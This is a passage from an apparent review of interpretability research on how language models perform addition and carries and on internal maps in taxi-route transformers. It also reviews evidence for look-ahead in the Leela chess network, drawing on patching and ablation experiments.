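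To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum a + b, approximated the activation for a with a helix, and patched the approximation into a run with a different first number. If the helix preserves the information needed for addition, the patch should raise the logit of a + b. They compared the helix with the full activation, a polynomial in a, and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which activations vary most and requires no assumptions about numbers. The helix, polynomial and PCA approximations each had nine components. The table gives the average rise in the logit of a + b at the best layer.

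| Task | Full activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix preserves about 86 percent of the full effect. It does worse than PCA in division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the model probably uses structure in these tasks that the formula leaves out. The last case is striking because the answer is a, which the model only has to copy.

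The helix also passed several checks. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers worked on the other 20 percent, and one fitted to numbers in random order had no causal effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

### The Clock algorithm

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. On the circle of period 10, 8 is at 288 degrees and 4 is at 144. Together they make 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2. Earlier researchers had found this method, the Clock algorithm, in small transformers trained only to add remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, carries it out in four steps:

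1. The model represents a and b as helices, each at its own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

They have good evidence for the third step's inputs and outputs. At some layers, patching in a nine-parameter helix for a + b at the final position worked better than patching in a 27-dimensional PCA approximation. They also found 4,587 neurons, about 1 percent of the total, that sufficed for 80 percent of the prompts when they set all others to their averages. They described each of these neurons' inputs as a sum of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods. Substituting these descriptions for the real inputs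 preserved about 75 percent of the neurons' performance. The descriptions relied mostly on a and b in layers 14 to 18, and mostly on a + b in later layers.

The addition itself remains unexplained. To add angles, a network could use the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

which requires multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does something of this kind, but they could not isolate the multiplication.

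To test why a model would use circles when its activations already contain a line, they also fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers up to 99 and added numbers by adding positions along it. The fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997), but small errors in position are enough to turn 57 into 58. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80 percent of the time.

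The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama may use modified algorithms, and that the Clock could be one of several methods even in models that use it. Some small transformers add remainders with a different method, the Pizza algorithm, although later theoretical work treats the Clock and Pizza algorithms as versions of one abstract algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues mostly analysed Llama, while Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly analysed GPT-J, which may explain part of their disagreement.

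### Six months after August

The most detailed evidence for a shared addition mechanism nevertheless comes from Llama-3.1-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82 percent of month questions, 92 percent of weekday questions and 97 percent of hour questions.

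Llama could work out which month is six months after August in at least two ways. Language models represent the months on a circle with period 12, so Llama might move halfway around it. Alternatively, it might treat August as 8, compute 8 + 6 = 14, and convert 14 to February.

To find where Llama combines the month with the interval, Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream for small subspaces where interchange interventions have the predicted effect. For example, if a subspace holds the starting month, patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, these patches at the final position succeeded in 93 percent of cases for the month and 97.5 percent for the interval. Just after that MLP, success for the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and patching the answer began to work. Llama therefore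 does an important part of the calculation in this MLP. Yet at the final position, probes did not reliably detect a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues then patched results from one task into another. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question at layer 18, they expected Llama to answer February. Such patches worked about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly on its own, and at least 40 percent of the time in all three calendar tasks. They also moved the result of a month question into an ordinary addition. Llama then wrote the sum, such as 14, in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and the patch never made a month more likely.

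Sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21 for September, also produced different numbers when patched into an addition. A circle of period 12 would have put both sums at the same point, so this is strong evidence that Llama computes an ordinary sum first. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, patching still produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time, which suggests that many failures occur when Llama converts the number to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how that conversion works.

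The weekdays fit less well, because patching them into addition gave sums that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues corrected for this shift in their patching experiments but do not claim to understand how Llama represents the days as numbers.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons that do the adding in layer 18, selecting those whose output vectors lie largely in the subspace that holds the answer. Using a threshold they chose by eye, they found 28 for ordinary addition, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. The same threshold gave smaller sets for the calendar tasks, and every neuron in those sets was among the 28 except one for hours.

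Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95 to 24 percent. When Feucht and colleagues instead kept these 28 and set all other neurons in the layer to zero, accuracy was 86 percent. For month questions with intervals of up to twelve, accuracy fell from 81 to 37 percent without the 28 neurons and was 78 percent with only those neurons. The experiment left all other layers intact, so it does not show that the 28 neurons can add on their own. Most of the additional mistakes with only the 28 neurons occurred when both numbers were large, and the selection may have missed some neurons that track size.

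The neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the cluster of period 10 responds similarly to 4, 14 and 24, and its output vector lies mainly in the plane of the Fourier feature with that period. The plane comes from probes that Feucht and colleagues had trained only on ordinary sums.

Llama's MLPs can also perform the kind of multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depended mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the interval. In neuron 8887, for example, one value is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is large when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. But in ordinary addition, both values depended on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

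Finally, Feucht and colleagues steered the calendar tasks with the probes from ordinary addition. When they moved the activation on every circle to the angle of a chosen sum, such as 6, Llama tended to answer with the matching month, June, regardless of the question. This shows that directions learned from sums affect months, but the researchers had to multiply the circles' normal radius by 10. Even then, steering largely failed for some prompts, including "Three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of this scaling. The ablations and the patches between tasks are better evidence, because the ablations remove activations and the patches use activations of normal size.

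### Working out 18 + 4

Feucht and colleagues show how the neurons combine to answer what time it will be four hours after 18:00. Only remainders matter on each circle. The last column lists the numbers from 0 to 99 that fit that row and all rows above it.

| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of the sum | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the 50 even numbers |
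| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32, 42, 52, 62, 72, 82, 92 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | the same ten |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |

The circles of period 50 and 100 give the sum's approximate size. The nearest other candidates, 2 and 42, are each 20 away from 22, so any estimate between 13 and 31 picks out 22. The calculation needs no separate step for the carry because 18 and 4 add up as whole numbers on the longer circles.

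In principle, the circle of period 100 could do all this alone, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2, so the short periods make a rough estimate more precise. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, for instance from an even month number to the odd ones beside it.

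Goodfire compares the scheme to a residue number system, in which a computer stores a number as a set of remainders. Such a system can only distinguish numbers up to the least common multiple of its periods, which is 100 here. The numbers 14 and 114 therefore have the same position on each circle, which may explain why Llama sometimes answered 114 in the patching experiment.

### Rough size and last digit in other models

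Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku splits addition between separate paths in a similar way. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), they replaced a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then traced which of its features influence each other. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum, using a feature for results around 92. Another path determines the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

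The last-digit feature works like one entry in an addition table, with a different entry for 7 + 8, so it looks more like a heuristic than a rotation. But the two paths together do roughly what Llama's short and long circles do, and a table of last digits could be a more detailed description of the circle of period 10. The tracing method also works on an approximation of the MLPs, so it may not show how the computation is divided among the original neurons.

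The digit circuits of Baeumel and colleagues are consistent with circular representations in one respect. Their units circuit does not pass on carries, and neither would a circle of period 10, because the final angle does not record whether the sum went past a full turn. The tens digit is harder to match with a circle, because it stays constant for ten numbers and then jumps, which a single wave cannot do.

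Baeumel and colleagues also compared addition with subtraction. Of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, the two operations shared on average 19 percent for the units digit, 9 percent for the tens and 20 percent for the hundreds. If numbers are represented on a circle, subtraction is just addition turned in the opposite direction, so one might expect more overlap. Llama may use the same number representations for both operations but largely separate neurons for each.

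In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), Yan found that probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct could identify both the carries and the sum almost perfectly by layer 19. This agrees well with the finding of Feucht and colleagues, who located the calculation in layer 18 of a related model. Yan did not use interventions to test whether the model uses the carries.

The Fourier explanation applies less well to Gemma 4 12B, which belongs to another model family and writes numbers one digit at a time. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a 22-dimensional subspace through which they could change Gemma's answers to additions and subtractions. The 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features accounted for only 23 percent of that effect, compared with 84 percent for the 11 most aligned directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along Fourier features made the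 intended number the top answer in 52 percent of cases in Llama and in about 5 percent in Gemma, which is close to chance.

Gemma still has a shared representation of numbers, but in a different form. Juan and colleagues compared sums in text with the same sums in images. Reusing the subspace from one format in the other recovered about half of the causal effect, and this rose to 91 percent after they fitted a rotation and a change of scale. Circles with decimal periods are one way to share a representation across tasks, and other models need not use them to the same degree.

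The researchers also found that Gemma prepares the second digit while writing the first. The output layer reads 9 of the 22 dimensions to choose the current digit and cannot read the other 13. When the researchers combined the 9 dimensions from a run with the answer 52 with the other 13 from a run with the answer 57, Gemma still wrote 5 first but then favoured 7 over 2. Such swaps redirected the second digit in 77.6 percent of cases. Gemma therefore represents a future output, but this is weaker than look-ahead because the stored digit has almost no influence on the digit it is currently writing.

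### A rule or a term in a sum

A neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 would be a modulo rule in the catalogue of Nikankin and colleagues and a member of the period-10 cluster for Feucht and colleagues. Mathematically, these labels are compatible. If m = n − 2, the expression

(1/10) · [1 + 2cos(2πm/10) + 2cos(4πm/10) + 2cos(6πm/10) + 2cos(8πm/10) + cos(πm)]

equals 1 when n ends in 2 and 0 for every other whole number. A perfect detector for a last digit is therefore a sum of waves, and one can equally build a wave from ten such detectors with different weights. For even and odd numbers, the descriptions coincide completely, because cos(πn) is 1 for every even n and −1 for every odd n. No experiment on a parity neuron alone could tell whether it is a heuristic or a Fourier term.

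For longer periods, the shape of a neuron's response helps distinguish a rule from a wave. A detector for sums ending in 2 should respond only to those sums. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 2 changes gradually, so it also responds fairly strongly to sums ending in 1 or 3 and has the opposite sign for 7. The success of the wave descriptions in GPT-J favours the Fourier reading for that model. But Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test rule labels on the same neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as matching a rule at an overlap of 60 percent, which a wave could easily reach. A direct comparison would replace the neuron's real activation with each description's prediction and measure which better preserves the model's answers.

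In the plots for 18 + 4, individual neurons within a cluster push towards different angles, and their weighted sum points to 22's position. One neuron's contribution can therefore look wrong by itself, whereas an active rule in a bag of heuristics should usually favour numbers that fit its pattern, including the right answer. This is the best evidence that these neurons are terms in a common calculation, although it comes from one layer of one model.

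Like the shared neurons of Naganna and colleagues, reuse across tasks is weaker evidence for deciding between the two readings. A rule for sums ending in 4 could help compute both 6 + 8 and the month six months after August, if an earlier step converts August to 8.

A more demanding test would rotate a single circle at its normal size. Half a turn on the circle of period 20 changes the remainder after division by 20 by 10, and the circles with shorter periods remain consistent with the new answer. The answer 22 should therefore move towards 12 or 32, and 35 towards 25 or 45. If the Fourier explanation is right, the same two-dimensional rotation should work for every sum. Separately learned modulo rules could have up to 20 unrelated output directions, in which case a single rotation would probably not shift them all correctly. The steering experiments come close to this test, but they changed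 all the circles at once and at ten times their normal size.

Even if the Fourier explanation is right for Llama, the 28 neurons work in parallel and their outputs are added together, as in a bag of heuristics. But they jointly compute the sum, which later layers can turn into a number, an hour or a month. This small, reusable procedure contradicts the claim that nothing organises the rules, though Llama may still use a lookup to convert a sum of 14 into February.

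## What error patterns reveal about the mechanism

Researchers often infer a model's mechanism from its mistakes. For example, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) concludes from behavioural tests that language models add by "pattern matching, not robust rule induction". This inference assumes that a real procedure works on every input, so a model that fails on slightly unusual inputs must rely on narrow rules. But a procedure can also fail because it is too shallow or works with noisy values.

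### One digit of look-ahead in addition

People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes the answer from left to right. If it writes one digit per token, it has to write the hundreds digit before the tens digit, although a carry from the tens may change the hundreds. A model with three-digit tokens has the same problem at each boundary between tokens.

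Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models use a simple rule to choose each digit of a sum: they add up the digit's column and look only one column further to the right.

| Sum | Tens digits add to | Carry into the hundreds | First digit under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 + 235 = 582 | 7 | impossible | 5 |
| 347 + 265 = 612 | 10 | certain | 6 |
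| 347 + 255 = 602 | 9 | depends on the units | 5 or 6 |

If the tens digits add to t, the carry into the hundreds is t/10 rounded down, or (t + 1)/10 rounded down if the units carry a 1. The two values differ only when t = 9. In that case, the rule picks one of them at random and is wrong half the time.

Ten of the 100 possible pairs of tens digits add to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. With random digits, the undecidable case therefore arises 10 percent of the time, and the rule should get the first digit right in 95 percent of sums. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4 percent because they treat all 19 possible values of t as equally likely, although 9 is the most common.

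If models follow this rule, their apparent look-ahead has a shallow explanation. They can produce the 6 in 612 without anticipating a later step, because the digits that cause the carry are already in the prompt.

### How well the rule fits

Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, and Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three. They used 5,000 problems for each number of operands from two to eleven. All operands were three-digit numbers, and the models had to answer directly.

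Baeumel and colleagues used linear probes to test which digits of the answer models represent just before they write the first one. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes identified the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24 percent, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. The researchers conclude that these models disregard the units, but a model could represent whether the units produce a carry without representing the units digit itself.

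They also built five sets of 100 sums to test different kinds of carry. The table gives the accuracy of the first digit.

| Type of sum | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Tens add to 8 or less, no carry from the units | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add to 8 or less, carry from the units | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add to 10 or more | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add to 9, carry from the units | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add to 9, no carry from the units | 71% | 86% |

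The rule correctly predicts where the errors occur, but not how often they occur. A model that ignored the units would predict a carry equally often in the last two types of sum, since it could not distinguish them. Its two accuracies would then add up to 100 percent, whether it guessed or always gave the same answer. Mistral's add up to 148 percent and Gemma's to 167 percent. Unless the two types of sum differ in some other way, both models use information from the units, but unreliably.

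Across all two-operand sums, Gemma got the first digit right 97.1 percent of the time, or 98.0 percent when the prompt included a solved example. Mistral scored 94.6 and 97.5 percent. These results are close to the predicted 97.4 percent because two errors in the prediction roughly cancel out. Undecidable sums are about twice as common as Baeumel and colleagues assumed, and the models fail on them much less than half the time.

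The Llama test used six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634. The hundreds digits add to 9, so a carry from the tens causes a carry into the thousands. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on these sums, as the rule predicts. However, the test had no matching set in which the hundreds digits add to 9 without receiving a carry, so we can't check whether Llama uses the digits to the right of the hundreds.

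More operands make larger carries possible, so a single column determines the carry less often. The rule's predicted accuracy falls to 87.8 percent for four numbers and 66.4 percent for eight. With a solved example in the prompt, Mistral and Gemma come fairly close to these predictions, though they do worse than predicted with many operands. *The Lookahead Limitation*, in a revised abstract, calls the rule an upper bound on performance.

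A model with one digit of look-ahead can do better than guessing at random when the carry is uncertain. If the tens digits of four numbers add to 27, the units change the carry only if they add to 30 or more, which happens for about 2 percent of random digits. A model that always assumed the units would not change the carry would be right about 98 percent of the time in this case. The decline with more operands therefore supports a limited ability to anticipate carries, but not the specific rule of looking one digit ahead and guessing at random when the carry is uncertain.

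### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain similar errors differently. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, and they propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, the model will make mistakes mainly when Φ is close to a whole number.

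For the hundreds digit of 347 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, barely above 1. It is 0.82 for 347 + 235 and 1.12 for 347 + 265. Wen and colleagues fitted the noise to Qwen's errors and found a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would get the first digit wrong about 34 percent of the time for 347 + 255 and less than 1 percent of the time for each of the other two sums.

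The fitted curve explains much of the variation in Qwen's error rate (R² = 0.80). When Wen and colleagues steered activations from a lower carry towards a higher one, the digit changed. Wrong answers near a boundary changed with less steering than secure right answers did. In another experiment, they recomputed doubtful digits from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry, with 86.7 percent accuracy. Replacing the column-sum probe with the true value raised accuracy to 90.5 percent, and replacing the carry probe raised it to 96.0 percent, so the carry is the weaker part. Most of this evidence comes from the last layer, and it doesn't show which components compute the estimate.

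A noisy estimate could explain why Mistral and Gemma do better than chance. With Qwen's noise level, a model would get about 73 percent of random sums whose tens add to 9 right, close to the observed 71 to 86 percent. The comparison is rough because Qwen was adding more and longer numbers. The sum 340 + 260 would be a better test. Its tens add to 10, so the one-digit rule always gives 6. Φ is exactly 1 for this sum, so a noisy estimate would fall below it half the time.

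Both explanations describe one compact procedure for every column, limited either in depth or in precision, rather than a bag of heuristics. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found something closer to separate rules. In their causal analysis, a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry, and each handles carries of a different length. This also suggests that some transformers can look further than one column.

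### Newer tests of carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested larger models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they gave each model 100 sums of two numbers and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent for long numbers in every model that did not run code.

Two kinds of error account for 87.9 percent of Claude's mistakes, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini's. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds to 9 or fails to carry when it adds to 10. In a misalignment error, it shifts one of the numbers by a few places. Bie and colleagues include any incoming carry in the column's total. A total of 10 can therefore come from digits that add to 9 plus a carry of 1, which one digit of look-ahead can't settle, or from digits that add to 10 with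 no carry, which it can. The results confirm that errors cluster around the carry threshold, but a noisy estimate would explain them as well as the one-digit rule does.

Bie and colleagues also found that close carry errors are largely independent of each other. If a model makes a mistake at each close carry with probability p, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 74 percent when p = 0.02 and n = 15. They tested this on problems with 15 close carries, and for several models, the position of the first error roughly followed the predicted distribution. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply on long numbers even if the mechanism works equally well in every column, because there are more chances to fail.

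Misalignment also seems to come from how GPT-5 splits up its input. It reads numbers in groups of three digits, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. These failures seem to reveal little about how it carries digits.

A model that writes out its working can put each carry into the text and read it back later, so results for direct answers may not apply to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) transferred written reasoning between two versions of a model on 100 additions and found that it clearly affected the answers. The same study also tried to change carries through the model's activations. Those experiments did not support a simple account of how the model computes carries, though the study notes that the activations may still contain information about them.

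### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew a more general conclusion from the brittleness of transformers they trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and the direction of each turn, such as north or southwest, but no map. They trained one model on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

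All three models appeared to have learned the city's layout. They produced valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new origin-destination pairs, and the first model found the shortest route in 97 percent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then looked for inconsistencies. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 on this compression test, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. In another test, they forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it ranked least likely. When they forced detours at 10 percent of turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 6 percent. The random-walk model was much more robust, but its share still fell to 51 percent when detours came at 75 percent of turns.

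Finally, they reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they reconstructed a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate, and it was far more accurate. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map and was not just making occasional mistakes.

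### Inside the random-walk model

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the same three models, in the versions Vafa and colleagues released. It studies the random-walk model in most detail and finds a highly faithful map inside it.

Averaging the model's activations at each intersection and subtracting the overall average gave one direction per intersection. On new rides, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. Probes could also predict which intersection each legal move leads to, with 89 percent accuracy at intersections they had not been trained on.

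To test whether the model uses its map, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. They took a position one move from the destination and replaced the direction representing it in the activations with the direction for another intersection, from which a different move leads to the destination. The model chose the correct move for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8 percent of cases when they used random intersections.

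The model also represents the compass direction of its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this "goal compass", more than 99 percent of the model's moves remained legal, but it reached only 23 percent of distant destinations, down from 94 percent.

Researchers trace the taxi model's errors to how it tracks its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions that lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap, which is called superposition. The signal for the true position usually dominates, but it weakens when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Signals for other intersections can then become active, and the model may choose a move that is legal at one of them but not where the taxi is. These situations make up 0.1 percent of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4 percent in the kind of test used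 to reconstruct the map, where they account for 57 percent of the illegal moves.

This may also explain why the control with random mistakes gave a better map, since a model that confuses one intersection with another does not make mistakes at random.

To test their account, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, eliminating about two-thirds of these failures. Success under detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, eliminating about a quarter of the failures, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of position therefore convincingly explains most errors in the reconstructed map, but explains the detour failures less completely.

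The other two models have much weaker maps by the same measures.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection predicted by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Error in following an imposed compass direction | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success under detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

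Vafa and colleagues' conclusion thus seems wrong for the random-walk model but roughly right for the other two. Even for those two, the low figures depend partly on the method. Their linear probe recovered the shortest-route model's current intersection 91 percent of the time, so this model does represent its position in some form.

The model that nearly always finds the shortest route looks most like a planner, but it has one of the poorest maps. The random-walk model has an accurate map, but Beckmann and colleagues do not show that it plans. It can navigate without comparing routes by applying a single rule of thumb to its map, which is to favour legal moves that point towards the destination.

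### From a failure to a mechanism

Failures are good evidence for a mechanism if it predicts which inputs will fail and competing explanations predict something else. The one-digit rule predicts errors on sums whose tens digits add to 9, but a noisy estimate predicts errors in many of the same places, so these errors only partly distinguish the two. Poor performance on detours or long numbers is much weaker evidence for a bag of heuristics, because nearly any imperfect mechanism could produce it. Nikankin and colleagues tested a more specific prediction, which failed: that wrong answers come from prompts with too few matching heuristics.

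Robust behaviour doesn't rule out a bag of heuristics, because a bag that covers enough patterns need not be brittle. Vafa and colleagues tested two Othello models under detours. The one trained on championship games broke down immediately, while the one trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly. Yet OthelloGPT, which also learned from synthetic games, seems to find legal moves largely through hundreds of local pattern detectors.

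Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model by a network's internal representations rather than its accuracy. They point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a lookup table without having a model of the game. Conversely, a chess network can represent the solution to a puzzle internally and still play the wrong move.

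## Interventions on future moves in a chess network

Good chess often depends on what happens several moves later, so a chess network allows a more direct test of the two explanations than arithmetic or Othello does. In June 2024, Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead or relies purely on heuristics by changing its activations on the squares where later moves of a puzzle's solution would land.

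### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

Each of the network's 15 layers has 24 attention heads, which can move information from any square to any other. The network's last step scores a move using only the final vectors for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers also store information about a future move on the squares where it starts and ends. In the knight puzzle, information about the mate should then be on h4, where the rook will land.

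They wanted positions in which simple heuristics were likely to fail. As a stand-in for such heuristics, they used a much smaller chess network with 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. They started from 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The small network gave none of the player's moves in the solution more than 10 percent probability.
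- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 percent.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles passed.

Patching also required an altered version of each puzzle's board. If the altered board differs too much from the original, nearly every activation changes, and patching reveals nothing specific. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants of each position by adding or removing one pawn or moving one other piece. They kept a variant only if Leela's probability for the original solution fell below 10 percent while the small network's preference for it hardly fell. From these, they chose the variant that changed the small network's output least. Simple heuristics should mostly miss that the alteration ruins the solution, so patching should mainly reveal components that do something more sophisticated.

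### Effects of a move not yet played

Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. If p starts at 50 percent, a drop of 1.5 in log odds lowers it to 18 percent.

The first experiment patched activations from the altered board's run into the original run, one square in one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, the two boards differ at h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in an early layer, h4 in a middle layer, and g6, where the knight lands, in a late layer. The averages over all puzzles follow the same order. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50 to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log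 odds by 0.55 on average, out of 61 squares.

Patching whole attention heads singled out head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12). An attention head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which determine how much information one square receives from the other. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 weights to zero. In the knight puzzle, this weight would carry information from h4, the third move's target, to g6, the first move's target.

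Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the later move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook makes the third move, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from its new square. To test this, the researchers cut these heads' connections out of that square, except the one to the square the rook comes from. They used only puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third move, so that the move had consequences to analyse. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Cutting the connections in heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

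Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where h_y is the activation vector at y, h_t is the vector at the first move's target square, and U, V and c are learned. The prediction is the square with the highest score. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92 percent of puzzles it had not been trained on, compared with 15 percent for a copy of the network with random weights. Such accuracy is possible only because the selected puzzles have nearly forced solutions. The interventions provide the evidence that Leela uses this information.

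Jenner and colleagues found similar results for Leela's value network, which predicts the outcome of the game and shares most of its layers with the policy network.

### What a defender of heuristics can still say

Jenner and colleagues deliberately selected unusual puzzles, and they claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They chose their filters without consulting the results of their interventions, so the selection did not guarantee that future squares would matter. But skill at puzzles differs from skill at full games. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) further trained BT4, a newer and larger Leela network, on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, while its rating in games without search fell by about 260 points. An explanation of how Leela solves puzzles may therefore leave out much of what makes it strong in ordinary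 games.

The small network is also an imperfect stand-in for heuristics. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could contain many rules that the small network lacks. One rule might detect that a rook can reach the edge of the board near a boxed-in king, register this on h4, and favour a sacrifice on g6. Patching h4 or cutting the link from h4 to g6 would then disrupt Leela's choice of move as much as if Leela were looking ahead.

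The result for piece-movement heads is harder to explain with separate rules, because the damage depends on cutting the heads that match a piece that has not yet reached the square. The rules would also have to cover very many arrangements of pieces, whereas the head L12H12 carries the information in many different puzzles. Leela therefore seems to have a mechanism more general than one rule per arrangement, although it could still be specialised for sacrifices.

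The choice of puzzles makes this a serious possibility. In 83 percent of them, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original Lichess puzzles is 47 percent. When Jenner and colleagues analysed the remaining puzzles, most effects were weaker but similar in kind. The exception was L12H12, where removing the single weight did less damage in these puzzles than removing the other 4,095. The evidence that future squares matter therefore extends beyond sacrifices, except for the evidence about this link in L12H12.

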